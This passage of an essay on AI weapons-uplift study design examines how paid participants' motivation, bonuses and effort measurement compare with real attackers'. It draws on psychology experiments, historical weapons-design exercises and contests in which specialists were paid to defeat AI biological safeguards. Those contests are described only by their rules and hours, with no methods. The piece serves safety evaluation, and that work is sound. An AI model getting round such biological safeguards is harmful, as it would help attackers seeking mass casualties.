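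No study will run for five years, and none needs to copy Aum's bad management. Organisers should concentrate on giving participants enough time and reason to return after a failure, because paid participants differ most clearly from Aum in having less of both. Reporting results after, say, two, eight and twenty weeks would let readers judge a chatbot's effect separately for people who soon give up and people who keep coming back.

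## Can people who mean no harm play an attacker well?

Giving participants more time helps only if they spend it roughly as an attacker would, and they may not. The task may repel them, so that they avoid the most harmful options or work half-heartedly. Or they may not mind the task but have no stake in it, because nothing happens to them if the plan would fail. These problems need different remedies. A bonus for a good plan gives participants a stake, but it won't necessarily make them comfortable with planning a massacre, and being paid extra for it could make the discomfort worse.

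### Does pretending to hurt people put participants off?

*Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which participants acted out violence against a research assistant, for example by firing a replica gun in his face or drawing a rubber knife across his throat. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third group made similar but innocent movements, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. Everyone knew that nobody would get hurt. The researchers measured the resistance of participants' blood vessels, which rises under some kinds of stress.

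| Group | Rise in resistance before the act | Rise after the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless acts | 29 | −28 |

People who performed the pretend harm showed clearly more stress than either of the other groups. The gap was already there before the first act, after they had thought about it for only a minute (about 90 against 30). Cushman and colleagues concluded that people dislike the act itself, even when they know it is harmless. Sympathy for the victim can't easily explain the gap, because the people who watched saw him suffer the same pretend injuries. The dislike showed no clear sign of wearing off over five acts.

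The stress readings varied widely between people, and the researchers had to discard about a third of the participants' physiological data, mostly because of equipment faults and errors. Only one person refused to perform any of the acts, so the experiment shows that people can play a role they find unpleasant. It can't show whether they play it worse, because the figures measure stress rather than performance.

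The aversion people feel to stabbing someone with a rubber knife may also not extend to typing a plan. Cushman and colleagues suggest that signing a torture order or pressing a button to release a bomb may not trigger the aversion, because neither movement looks or feels like violence. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* treats the aversion as learned, so that an action that has led to bad results before feels bad even when it is now harmless. If so, few students will have learned an aversion to filling in a spreadsheet, because few have hurt anyone by doing it.

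Distance also seems to weaken negative feelings about killing. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* reports an experiment in which people who operated an insect-killing machine remotely felt less bad than those close to it (5.06 against 5.91 on a scale of negative emotion). The remote operators killed slightly more insects, but the difference could easily have been chance. People at a desk may therefore feel less reluctance, although this experiment gives only weak evidence that they would act differently.

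Participants in a planning exercise may still be upset by the thought of the victims. In Cushman and colleagues' experiment, people who only watched the acts reported feeling as bad afterwards as those who performed them. Someone who has to choose a target or estimate casualties could react the same way, and might settle for a less deadly plan without saying so. The RAND cell that disputed its premise might have been acting on distaste, but its objection could just as well have been practical. Such distress shouldn't affect a laboratory trial in which participants grow harmless cells, because nothing in the work resembles hurting anyone.

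The reaction also differs between people. Those with stronger stress responses were somewhat less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, with a correlation of about −0.3 in each of the paper's two studies. Organisers who tell recruits plainly what the exercise involves will probably lose some of the more squeamish ones before it starts, which would make the remaining participants more like attackers.

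### Would participants rather lose money than lie?

A real attacker usually has to deceive suppliers, neighbours or officials, and most people are more reluctant to lie than economists used to assume. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016) combined 90 studies of 44,390 people in 47 countries. In a typical study, participants roll a die or toss a coin in private, report the result and receive more money for a higher report. Researchers can't identify individual liars, but they can compare the group's reports with what chance would produce.

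If the highest report paid $1 and the lowest paid nothing, honest people would average 50 cents each, and people who always lied to earn the most would average $1. The actual average was equivalent to about 62 cents, so people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the amount at stake to as much as $50 made almost no difference. Abeler and colleagues concluded from further experiments with more than 1,600 people that participants wanted both to be honest and to look honest. Fewer participants exaggerated when the researchers could see the true result.

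Little of this applies to a plan that nobody will use. A participant who invents a cover story for a fictional company hasn't deceived anyone, since the judges know it is fiction. Abeler and colleagues also left out studies with hypothetical payoffs. The wish to look good could still matter, because a participant who worries what the organisers will think of someone who writes an ingenious and cruel plan may hand in a tamer one. Nobody has shown that this happens in uplift studies, but letting people submit plans under pseudonyms would be an easy precaution.

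The die-rolling results are more relevant to whether participants obey the rules. Someone in the internet-only arm who secretly uses a chatbot at home, or claims hours they did not work, deceives the researchers for a real benefit. The results suggest that people pass up many opportunities to gain by lying. They don't show how many people cheat, because a group's average could come from a few who lie as much as possible or from many who lie a little.

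### What a stake changed in mock crimes

Researchers who study lie detection can't ask people to commit real crimes, so they stage mock ones. A participant might take money from an office on the researchers' instructions and then try to convince an interviewer of their innocence. Some researchers promise a reward to participants who convince the interviewer.

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003), the best-known review of research on how liars behave, found that signs of lying were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed. The effect was stronger when success reflected on who they were than when it earned them money. A later meta-analysis, *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014), found that neither motivation nor the use of students as participants made much difference to how detectable lies were overall. Both findings could be right if motivation changes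 particular signs without making liars much easier to catch.

Comparing mock crimes with real ones is harder. A guilty suspect may go to prison, while a participant loses a small reward, and in real cases researchers often can't be certain who was lying. The lack of a large difference between students and non-students is reassuring about the use of students as participants, but less reassuring about the low stakes.

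These studies also measure how people behave under questioning, which has little to do with how well they plan. Still, they give us reason not to assume that a bigger stake always makes someone better at a task. If DePaulo and colleagues are right, the liars who most wanted to succeed gave themselves away more.

### Three physicists design a bomb

The National Security Archive (2025) describes the *Nth Country Experiment*, which tested whether a country with limited resources could design a nuclear weapon from published sources. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked two physicists who had just earned their doctorates to produce a design within a year. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The remaining two finished the design that December, after about three person-years of part-time work. A veteran weapons designer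 later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

They spent around 6,000 hours on the project, assuming a working year of about 2,000 hours. That is 25 times the most that any three-person cell in RAND's exercise could have spent. They had no wish to bomb anyone, and they didn't find out whether the design would work until after their final briefing. They were on research appointments, which the laboratory renewed after the first year, and they had careers to think about. One of them spent his career in weapons development and eventually became the US Air Force's chief scientist.

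In their report, they wrote that the wartime staff at Los Alamos, who built the first atomic bombs, had advantages over them, including "the motivational climate in which they worked." Their own advantages were knowing that a bomb was possible and having two decades of later publications to read.

The physicists' taste in problems also affected how long they took. They had two basic designs to choose from and took the harder one, partly because they expected it to be more efficient and easier to develop further. But they also found it a "more sophisticated challenging and hence appealing problem", and admitted that they could have finished the other much sooner. Two reviewers commented that this was a logical choice for a scientist, but that a government might care more about quick results. A similarly able but less curious team would therefore probably have needed less time.

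The experiment probably understates how long a typical team would have needed. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the laboratory's representative suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had to produce only a design. To build the weapon, a country would have needed factories, several hundred staff and, above all, the nuclear material. The experiment is good evidence that able people without malice will persist with an absorbing problem at a desk, but little evidence of how they would handle years of dull or dangerous work.

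### Government teams that built and bought things

In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency had a small team set up a working germ production plant in Nevada in 1999 and 2000, using equipment that anyone could buy. The team made only harmless bacteria. *The New York Times* disclosed the project in September 2001, but its report gave more detail on what the team had built than on how hard it had worked.

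The team succeeded, but unlike Aum Shinrikyo it had government money and no reason to fear a police raid. Having less at stake than an attacker can therefore be an advantage, because a paid team can work openly, ask for help and fix mistakes without worrying that someone has noticed them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested whether its investigators could buy dangerous materials under false pretences. In 2007, it reported that they had obtained a genuine licence for radioactive materials within 28 days for a company that existed only on paper. In 2016, it reported that they had tried again with three fake companies and obtained a licence for one of them.

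These investigators had to lie to real officials, which is closer to the situation that Abeler and colleagues studied than writing a fictional plan is. They did so presumably because lying was their job and served a purpose they believed in. They were on salaries, but they had a professional stake in finding a weakness, and they learned from an official's decision whether they had succeeded. Participants in a planning exercise don't get that feedback, and the judges may give a high mark to a cover story that a suspicious clerk would have quickly seen through.

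### Professional hackers on a two-day job

Red teamers are security specialists whom organisations pay to attack their networks and find weaknesses. In *The Tularosa Study* (2019), Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues recruited 132 of them through contractors to test whether decoy computers hinder attackers. Each worked alone for two days, one on each of two simulated networks. The researchers offered a $25 gift card to anyone who would take psychological tests and wear a sensor, and 126 accepted. The other six wrote a longer report instead, so declining saved them no time.

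Many participants in the study described in *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020) took the role of attacker seriously. Many said they wanted to avoid detection, even though they had only a day. One connected the laptop to a wireless hotspot on the first day of the study to download more tools. Another reported switching to "more creative attacks" that the organisers had probably not considered. An attacker might think this way, but it also makes an experiment harder to control. The organisers banned Wi-Fi after the hotspot incident, which was sensible because everyone needed the same tools.

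Others were less engaged. Some thought the challenge was beneath them, some didn't pay attention to the briefing, and some ignored the break and finishing times. Ferguson-Walter doesn't say whether the last group stopped early, which would suggest low motivation, or kept working, which would suggest high motivation. Participants were supposed to record their progress in a chat program, but the number of messages ranged from none to 304 a day, and 17% sent none on at least one day. A low count doesn't necessarily indicate boredom, because someone absorbed in an attack might also send few messages.

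Misunderstandings could also look like low effort. The organisers told participants to report their findings to an outside team, mainly to encourage detailed notes. Some thought this meant they should only scout the network and leave the break-in to others. They would have scored poorly in a study that counted break-ins, even though they were following what they believed were their instructions.

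The organisers deliberately left out the "flags" that players collect for points in hacking contests, and the leaderboards that rank them. Ferguson-Walter argued that players might go after easy points instead of attacking as they normally would. But without flags, some participants had no clear way to tell when they were done. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also note that red teamers usually work in groups of two or three on jobs lasting one or two weeks, and that real attackers often decide for themselves when to stop.

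Personality tests support the idea that these people enjoy hard problems. They scored higher than a comparison group of 1,919 American adults on a scale of how much someone seeks out and enjoys demanding thought. They also scored higher than a large sample of internet users on conscientiousness, and on agreeableness, which includes trust and compliance. Ferguson-Walter observes that many hacker communities are known for lacking both. A compliant participant may work hard but stay within limits that a criminal would ignore.

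Nobody can directly compare study participants with real attackers, because criminals are unlikely to volunteer for a study that records every keystroke and would expose their methods. The Tularosa study shows that professionals can think like attackers for two days, but not how closely they match real attackers.

### Prizes for defeating safeguards

AI companies also pay outsiders to attack their products. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited specialists to try to defeat ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards on ten test questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single method that worked on all ten, and $10,000 to the first team to get past all ten with several methods. It could also give smaller awards for partial success. Participants had to be invited or have an application accepted.

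The prize puts participants in a position closer to an attacker's than hourly pay does, because hours of failure earn nothing unless OpenAI chooses to reward partial progress. Unlike a contestant, though, a real attacker doesn't lose everything if a stranger succeeds first. For a specialist with a 5% chance of winning the $25,000 top prize, the attempt is worth $1,250 on average, or 25 hours' pay at $50 an hour. Anyone who works much longer is probably doing it for reputation or enjoyment, or has overestimated their chances.

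OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify any hours, but Anthropic has published an estimate for a similar contest. In 2024, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to defeat its safeguards, for prizes of up to $15,000. They averaged about 16 hours each, roughly what Anthropic later allowed biologists in its planning trials. Some presumably worked far longer than others, and the most persistent matter most when a single success defeats the safeguard. Even so, a large prize and two months of free time evidently did not make the average contestant as persistent as an attacker.

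### Can curiosity do the work of malice?

Perhaps participants don't need to share an attacker's motives. The Livermore physicists worked for nearly three years on a problem they found interesting, longer than Aum took to go from first considering sarin to attacking the subway. Red teamers attack systems for a living without wishing to harm them. Aum's leaders were malicious, but they were also careless and easily bored. An able person who enjoys the work may well put more effort into each hour than someone who only wants the result.

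Professional pride can also give people a stake in succeeding that money doesn't. A GAO investigator who fails to find a real weakness has failed at their job, and an expert whose colleagues will read the plan has a reputation to protect. DePaulo and colleagues' finding that identity mattered more than money is consistent with this, although it concerns lying rather than planning.

But curious people pursue what interests them. The Livermore physicists chose the more appealing design over the quicker one, and some red teamers lost interest when the task seemed too easy. Real attackers have preferences too, as Aum's uranium trip to Australia suggests, although in theory a committed attacker should take whatever route works, however tedious.

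So paid participants don't necessarily lose interest sooner than attackers. Well-chosen professionals may match or outdo most attackers on a difficult design problem that can be worked on at a desk. Students paid by the hour may not, because they did not choose the problem and may not find it interesting. The gap is likely to be widest in work that nobody enjoys, such as repeating a failed procedure for the tenth time or checking every figure in a finished plan, because curiosity may run out before other motives do.

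Organisers could test whether participants are playing an attacker or just solving a puzzle by offering them a quick, dull method and a slow, interesting one, and asking them to explain their choice. If most choose the interesting method despite being told to succeed as soon as possible, they are probably solving a puzzle.

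## Does payment for results raise effort and quality?

Money is the obvious way to motivate participants once the work gets dull and their curiosity runs out. Participants in the Active Site and Scale AI trials earned hourly pay, but economists have run many experiments in which pay depends on results, with tasks ranging from pressing keys to escaping from a locked room. None of the experiments described here gave people an AI model, so they can only suggest how pay would change the way someone uses one.

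### Ten minutes of pressing keys

In about the simplest task possible, DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, had 9,861 people recruited online press the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes. Everyone received a flat $1 and scored a point for each pair of presses. The researchers randomly assigned people to 18 sets of terms, with about 550 people in each. Seven of them show how much pay mattered:

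| Terms, on top of the flat $1 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,521 |
| A gift of 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| A 1% chance of $1 per 100 points | 1,896 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |

A *piece rate*, meaning pay per unit of result, of 1 cent per 100 points raised the average score by a third. Multiplying the rate by ten added only another 7%, although it raised the average person's extra earnings from 20 cents to about $2.17. Much of the improvement came from people who would otherwise have barely tried. Without a piece rate, 20% of people scored below 1,000, compared with fewer than 8% under any of the piece rates.

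Scores were only 5% higher with the 40-cent gift, a difference that could be due to chance. Like the gift, a higher hourly wage doesn't depend on performance. Active Site raised its pay from about $17 an hour in 2025 to $26 or more in 2026, which may attract different recruits but probably won't make the same recruit work much harder.

Encouragement raised scores more than the gift did. Researchers told some people that many earlier participants had scored over 2,000, told others that they would see how they compared with everyone else, and asked others to try as hard as they could. Each message raised scores by 15 to 21%, at no extra cost.

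People also worked less hard for a small chance of a large payment than for a guaranteed payment of the same average value (1,896 versus 2,029). A prize that few can win, such as the one OpenAI offered for defeating its safeguards, may therefore motivate the typical contestant less than its size suggests.

A *threshold bonus*, paid for reaching a set score, worked well. People who could earn 40 cents by scoring 2,000 averaged around 2,150, nearly as much as those on the highest piece rate, who cost about five times as much. But their pace dropped in the last three minutes, when many had presumably reached 2,000, and an attacker would have no such reason to slow down after reaching a target.

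### Can a small payment make people try less?

Psychologists have long warned that money can replace people's own reasons for doing something, an effect called *crowding out*. In a 1971 experiment, Edward Deci had students play with a puzzle in three sessions and paid one group for solving it, but only in the second session. In the third, those students spent less time on the puzzle than students who had never been paid. Later experiments found the effect when pay depended on performance but not when people received a fixed sum. Hourly wages should therefore not reduce a participant's curiosity, but a bonus for results might.

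In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested how people performed while payment was still on offer, whereas Deci measured interest after payments had ended. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a test like those used for university admission. Everyone received 60 shekels for taking part, and each level of extra pay had 40 students.

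| Extra pay per correct answer | Average correct | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

The smallest payment seems to have hurt performance. Even a perfect score would have added only 5 shekels to the 60 that students received for taking part, and Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that mentioning money made students see the test as a badly paid job.

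The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. Neither the difference between no extra pay and 0.1 shekel (p = 0.09) nor the gain from no extra pay to 1 shekel (p = 0.07) is significant at the usual 5% level. Much of the first difference came from students who hardly tried. Eight of the 40 offered 0.1 shekel got nothing right, compared with four of the 40 offered nothing. Among students with at least 16 correct answers, those offered 0.1 shekel averaged 30.7 and those offered nothing averaged 33.1, a gap that could easily be chance.

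Ability mattered at least as much as pay. A reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News found that the largest gap between typical students at different pay levels was about 13 answers, the same as the gap between a fairly weak and a fairly strong student at a single pay level.

In a second experiment, 90 pairs of pupils collected door to door for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, those promised 1% of the takings collected 154, and those promised 10% collected 219. Here even the larger payment did not improve on no payment, possibly because the pupils already had a good reason to work. The same could be true of an AI company's employees, who may join a trial because they want to know whether their model is dangerous.

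DellaVigna and Pope found no crowding out. Their lowest rate, 1 cent per 1,000 points, was tiny even for online work, but it raised scores by 24%. They point out that pressing keys may not be interesting enough for payment to reduce people's interest in it. Their sample was also far larger than the Haifa one, so their result is less likely to be due to chance. A small bonus is probably risky mainly when people already enjoy or value the work. The bonuses that Active Site advertised for this autumn add a fifth or more to wages, so they are unlikely to seem insulting.

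People are also bad at predicting what will motivate others. In Gneezy and Rustichini's study, 53 other students earned money from another person's results and could use some of it to pay that person 0.1 shekel per answer. Forty-six chose to pay, overestimating the effect of such a small payment. The 208 academic experts whom DellaVigna and Pope surveyed instead underestimated the effect of the tiny piece rate, by more than 200 points on average. Organisers of an uplift study should therefore be wary of their instincts about pay.

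### A month's income for the right answer

More effort raises scores on tasks like pressing keys quickly, but on reasoning questions it may only make people surer of a wrong answer. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested how much extra thinking helps by offering bonuses to 1,236 students in Nairobi. All of them first answered two questions for a flat fee. They then learned that a correct answer to one of the next two questions, chosen at random, would earn a bonus. The bonus was $1.30 in some sessions, a normal amount for such experiments, and $130 in others, more than the typical student's monthly income.

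People often get these questions wrong. Some had a tempting but false answer. For example, if a bat and a ball together cost 110 shillings and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. For others, students had to work out a probability or decide which cards to turn over to test a rule.

| Type of question | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Correct with $130 bonus | Extra time with $130 bonus |
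|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting false answer | 38% | 48% | 35% |
| Probability, abstract | 11% | 8% | 47% |
| Probability, with a diagram | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| Card rule, abstract | 19% | 14% | 30% |
| Card rule, everyday setting | 59% | 62% | 28% |

Only the improvement on the first type was statistically significant. On a sixth task, which tested whether an irrelevant number influenced people's estimates, students were as easily misled with the larger bonus as with the smaller one. Across all the tasks, they spent 39% longer on each question when $130 was at stake, but that was only 72 extra seconds. None of them used the full 100 minutes they had for the session.

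It seems odd that students who could win a month's income stopped after another minute or so. Enke and colleagues could not tell whether the students found thinking too unpleasant, believed they were already right or saw no point in continuing. Students were fairly confident in their answers, most of which were wrong, and the larger bonus barely changed their confidence. Those who spent longer did slightly better, by about one percentage point per extra minute.

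Enke and colleagues think that solving most of these problems requires looking at them the right way, which is hard to achieve just by trying harder. The first type is an exception because a student who doubts the tempting answer can quickly check it. Similarly, a bonus might persuade a participant to check a figure from a chatbot, but that would help only if they knew how.

These results fit a 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth, which Enke and colleagues quote as concluding that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives". Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and students for forecasts, and they still expected raising the incentive from $1.30 to $130 to improve performance by about 25%.

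The experiment probably understates how much pay could improve an attack plan, because Enke and colleagues deliberately chose questions that tend to mislead people. Much of the work on a plan is finding sources, reading them and taking notes, and an extra hour of that will usually turn up something.

Ordinary tests fall somewhere in between. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Importance of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation for Measuring IQ* (2013), people spent more time on IQ questions, and so scored higher, if they liked the questions or could earn money from them. Whether they were paid seemed to matter more than how much. Enke and colleagues also reviewed studies that paid students for good results on school and standardised tests. Where payment helped, scores rose by about 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations. In the invented trial from earlier, where the standard deviation of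 marks was 2 points, that would be 0.2 to 0.3 points. If a bonus raised marks by that much in both arms, the measured uplift would not change.

Very large stakes may even harm performance by causing *choking*, which means doing worse because too much depends on the result. In 2009, Ariely and colleagues studied how large payments affect choking in tasks that required creativity, memory or a steady hand, such as throwing darts. The Nairobi students gave slightly fewer correct answers to the two abstract types of question when the stakes were high, but chance could explain both drops. Choking is probably a greater danger in the laboratory than at a desk. A participant's hands may shake when $2,000 depends on their next attempt to transfer tiny volumes of liquid, whereas someone who has weeks to try again should feel less pressure.

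### Bonuses for escaping from a room

Escape rooms are closer to attack planning, because a team has to search for information, combine it and solve unfamiliar problems. In *The Effect of Incentives in Nonroutine Analytical Team Tasks*, Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues (2024) studied more than 700 teams of ordinary customers (3,308 people) who did not know they were in an experiment. Teams had 60 minutes to finish, and the researchers offered some of them about €10 per person for finishing within 45.

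Teams with the bonus were more than twice as likely to finish within 45 minutes. They were also faster over much of the range of finishing times, so the bonus did more than help a few teams that would otherwise have just missed the target. To test whether the money caused the improvement, Englmaier and colleagues gave some other teams the 45-minute target without a bonus and offered others the bonus for finishing within the normal 60 minutes. Performance improved with the bonus, regardless of the target.

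Customers had paid to be there and presumably enjoyed puzzles, but the bonus did not seem to reduce their enthusiasm. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 268 teams of students who were paid to take part and were more like participants in an uplift study. The bonus again more than doubled the share of teams that finished within 45 minutes.

Every team could ask the staff for up to five hints without losing the bonus. Student teams asked for more hints when offered the bonus, but customers did not ask for significantly more. Participants in an uplift study might respond to a bonus as the students did. Those in the model arm could ask the chatbot more questions, while those in the internet-only arm would have nobody to ask. A bonus could then widen the gap between the arms, and the wider gap would be more realistic if attackers also take whatever help they can get.

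How the teams organised themselves may explain part of the improvement. In surveys, student teams with a bonus expressed more desire for a leader. In a further experiment, the researchers encouraged randomly chosen teams to pick a leader, and this improved their performance about as much as a bonus had. RAND's three-person cells and Anthropic's biology teams could improve in this way, but OpenAI's biologists and Anthropic's chemists could not, because they worked alone.

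Ranking teams against one another seems to affect them unevenly. *The Efficacy of Tournaments for Nonroutine Team Tasks*, by the same researchers, describes an experiment with more than 1,700 people in which concern about how others would see them motivated mainly the best teams. Ranking would therefore do little to raise the average score, but it could help an organiser learn what the most capable participants can do.

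A bonus is probably more effective in an escape room than in attack planning. An escape room is designed so that an ordinary team can solve it within an hour, and the team knows at once whether it has succeeded. Someone drafting an attack plan may spend the extra effort on an idea that could never have worked, and learn this only when the judges return their marks, if at all.

### When pay for results discourages new ideas

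Some psychologists argue that pay for results encourages people to repeat what has worked before, which would be a serious drawback in a task where the familiar approach fails. Ederer and Manso (2013) tested this in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* with a computer game in which people ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a site in the business district and a recipe that sold well there. The best site was near the school, but it needed a different recipe, so people who moved usually lost money at first.

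The researchers compared three ways of paying people, with about 50 people in each group:

| Pay | Ended at the best site |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds only | 80% |

People who earned a share of profits from the start did worse than people on a fixed wage, because every failed experiment cost them money and so they kept adjusting the old manager's recipe. People on a fixed wage explored freely but less methodically, and only 55% kept careful records of what they had tried. A third group could fail without penalty for ten rounds and then had an incentive to succeed, and 82% of them kept careful records.

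Another group had the third kind of pay but knew that the game would end early if their first ten rounds went badly. Only 45% of them found the best site. When the researchers promised a consolation payment if the game ended early, 65% found it.

With groups this small, gaps of 20 points are barely statistically significant. An independent team, including researchers in Shanghai and Singapore, has registered a replication of the main comparison and planned to run it from March 2025 to April 2026.

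If the result holds, organisers who pay for every completed step of a project may get cautious, conventional work. A reward for each correct answer might have made OpenAI's participants rely even more on familiar techniques. Hourly pay leaves participants free to try something that may fail, an advantage its critics tend to overlook.

Real attackers may also work under poor incentives. A pay scheme that gave participants time to fail and then rewarded success might make them better at exploring different approaches than Aum Shinrikyo's members, whose leader wanted quick results.

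### Who applies when pay depends on results?

Pay can also change who does the work. Ederer and Manso cite economist Edward Lazear's 2000 study of a firm that switched its windscreen fitters from fixed wages to piece rates. Productivity rose, but such a rise can happen without anyone working harder. Suppose half the fitters install four windscreens a day and half install six, for an average of five. If the slower half leave after the switch and the firm replaces them with people who install six, the average rises by 20%, to six, although nobody has changed pace.

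The same could happen in an uplift study that advertises a large bonus for success. People who expect to do well would be more likely to apply, and cautious people might look for an ordinary hourly job instead. They may have good reason to, since Ederer and Manso found that more cautious people did worse when they earned a share of the profits.

It is hard to say whether a bonus would make participants more like attackers. It would attract confident people who want money. People join violent groups for other reasons, and many of them have little talent for laboratory work. If the recruits were more capable than most attackers, participants in the internet-only arm would do better than most attackers without AI. The measured uplift could then be too high or too low, for the same reason that it can be when participants make more attempts than attackers would.

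Selection can also happen after recruitment. Some of DellaVigna and Pope's recruits left after seeing their terms, and the share who left differed somewhat between the sets of terms, though too little to change the results much. Enke and colleagues didn't mention a bonus until students had finished the first part of the session, so the bonus could not affect who turned up. The difference in results between $1.30 and $130 therefore shows how the same kind of person responds to money.

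### What could a bonus buy in an uplift study?

A bonus would most likely lead participants to spend more time and attention, especially those who were not trying very hard. The median biologist in OpenAI's study stopped after about three of the five hours allowed. If a bonus lengthened that session by 39%, as the $130 did for the Nairobi students, the biologist would have worked for about 4.2 hours. Participants might use the extra time to write down details they had found but left out.

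Even a modest increase in effort could matter when success takes many attempts. In the invented three-step project from earlier, a chatbot doubles the chance of success on each attempt. If people make six attempts at each step, about 10% succeed without the chatbot and 40% with it. If a bonus leads them to make eight attempts, an increase of a third, about 18% succeed without it and 58% with it. The difference between the arms grows from 30 points to 39, although the chatbot is no better than before.

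This assumes that both arms respond equally, but they may not. In the key-pressing experiment, doubling the bonus for reaching a threshold, from 40 to 80 cents, made little difference to people who were far below it. People without a chatbot may start further from success, so a bonus for passing a high threshold could motivate them less.

Payment is less likely to produce the insight that makes a plan work. Even when offered a month's income, the Nairobi students could not reason their way to the right method, and a bonus may not help a novice who misunderstands a procedure to carry it out. Enthusiasm doesn't replace knowledge of the subject, although over several weeks a bonus might encourage the kind of reading that seems to have helped RAND's highest-scoring cell.

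None of the experiments show whether a bonus would keep someone working for months. The key-pressing task took ten minutes, the Haifa test 45, an escape room at most an hour and the Nairobi sessions at most 100 minutes. The piece rates for windscreen fitters applied to a regular job, but fitting a windscreen is routine work that a trained person expects to complete. The Active Site trial shows that an hourly wage and a completion bonus can bring people back almost every day for eight weeks, but not that they would keep returning for many months if the same experiment failed repeatedly.

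Working harder also can't make up for much of the difference in time between a trial and a real attempt. If a bonus made Active Site's participants a third more productive, they would do 208 hours' worth of work in their 156 hours. Someone working half-time on a weapon for a year would put in about 1,000 hours. To measure what people can achieve in that time, organisers would mostly have to pay for it. At $30 an hour, paying 153 people for 1,000 hours each would cost about $4.6 million in wages alone, more than twice the total cost of the trial.

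## How can a study measure effort and handle dropouts?

Organisers who pay a bonus for results still need to know whether people worked harder because of it. They can't observe effort directly, so they have to infer it from hours, clicks, questionnaires and the work itself. The model makes this more difficult because it changes how people work as well as how hard they work, so the same measurement can reflect different levels of effort in the two arms.

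### Hours, attempts and clicks

A study can most easily record how much of the permitted time people use. But someone who leaves early, as most of OpenAI's participants did, may have finished, run out of ideas or stopped caring.

Attendance records have a different weakness, because people can be present without doing much work. Active Site's attendance rule excluded anyone who signed in and left, but not someone who stayed and chatted for half the afternoon.

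Counting attempts can give a misleading measure of persistence because people stop trying once they succeed. Participants in the Active Site trial who succeeded at growing cells needed a median of three attempts with models and four without. The lower number reflects better results rather than less patience. The medians also leave out everyone who gave up, whose persistence organisers most need to know about. It would be more useful to measure the share of people who tried again after each failure and how soon they did so.

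Hong and colleagues also used monitoring software that recorded which programs and websites people had open and how long they were active in each. Active screen time is a reasonable measure of effort for a planning exercise, but much laboratory work happens at the bench. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends watching participants directly, both for safety and to collect data. An observer could see whether someone calmly repeats a failed step or wanders off. But people may work harder when someone is watching, and an observer who can see a chatbot on the screen knows which arm the participant is in.

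Counts of prompts and searches are hard to compare between arms. The people with models made fewer internet searches than those without, presumably because they asked the models instead. Comparing a person with their own earlier record makes more sense, though someone whose searches halve between the second week and the sixth may be losing interest or may have learned what they needed.

Self-ratings have a similar problem. On the NASA Task Load Index, the workload questionnaire that Active Site used, average reported effort fell slightly in both arms, and a little more in the model arm. If the models saved labour, ratings should fall even among people who cared as much as ever, so a lower rating doesn't show whether participants had less work to do or were trying less hard. Asking "How much more could you have done today?" might measure effort better, although people paid by the hour have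 some reason to answer "not much".

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises organisers to log active and idle time, revisions and queries to the AI, and to include attention checks. One reason it gives is that access to AI may itself make people more motivated. It also recommends reporting results with and without an adjustment for time spent. The unadjusted result should come first, because if a chatbot keeps someone working for two extra hours and they succeed in the second hour, adjusting for time removes some of the help the chatbot gave.

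### Signs of low effort in the answers

Test researchers often judge effort from how people answer instead of asking them how hard they tried. In 2005, the psychologists Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed a measure called response-time effort. The researcher sets a minimum time for each question, short enough that anyone who answers faster can't have read it properly. A person's score is the share of questions on which they took at least that long. Someone who rushes through 10 of 50 questions scores 0.8.

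This works well for catching people who click at random on a multiple-choice test. It would be useful for the shorter biology questions in a benchmark study, but much less useful for an attack plan, which is in effect one question that takes two days. It also can't detect someone who reads every question carefully and then settles for a poor answer.

Researchers can also measure effort by looking for a decline in performance over a long session. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, places the same question near the beginning for some students and near the end for others. Students tend to get a question right less often when it comes late, and the drop is steeper in some countries. Because the question is the same, its difficulty can't explain the drop, but researchers can't easily tell whether students were tired or had stopped caring. This method also misses students who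 made no effort from the start, because their performance wouldn't decline.

Organisers of a benchmark trial could test whether effort falls over time by shuffling the order of the tasks. Any decline would probably be clearer in the internet-only arm, because a bored participant with a chatbot can keep copying good answers until the end. Active Site could not have shuffled its tasks freely, because participants had to grow cells before they could produce a virus.

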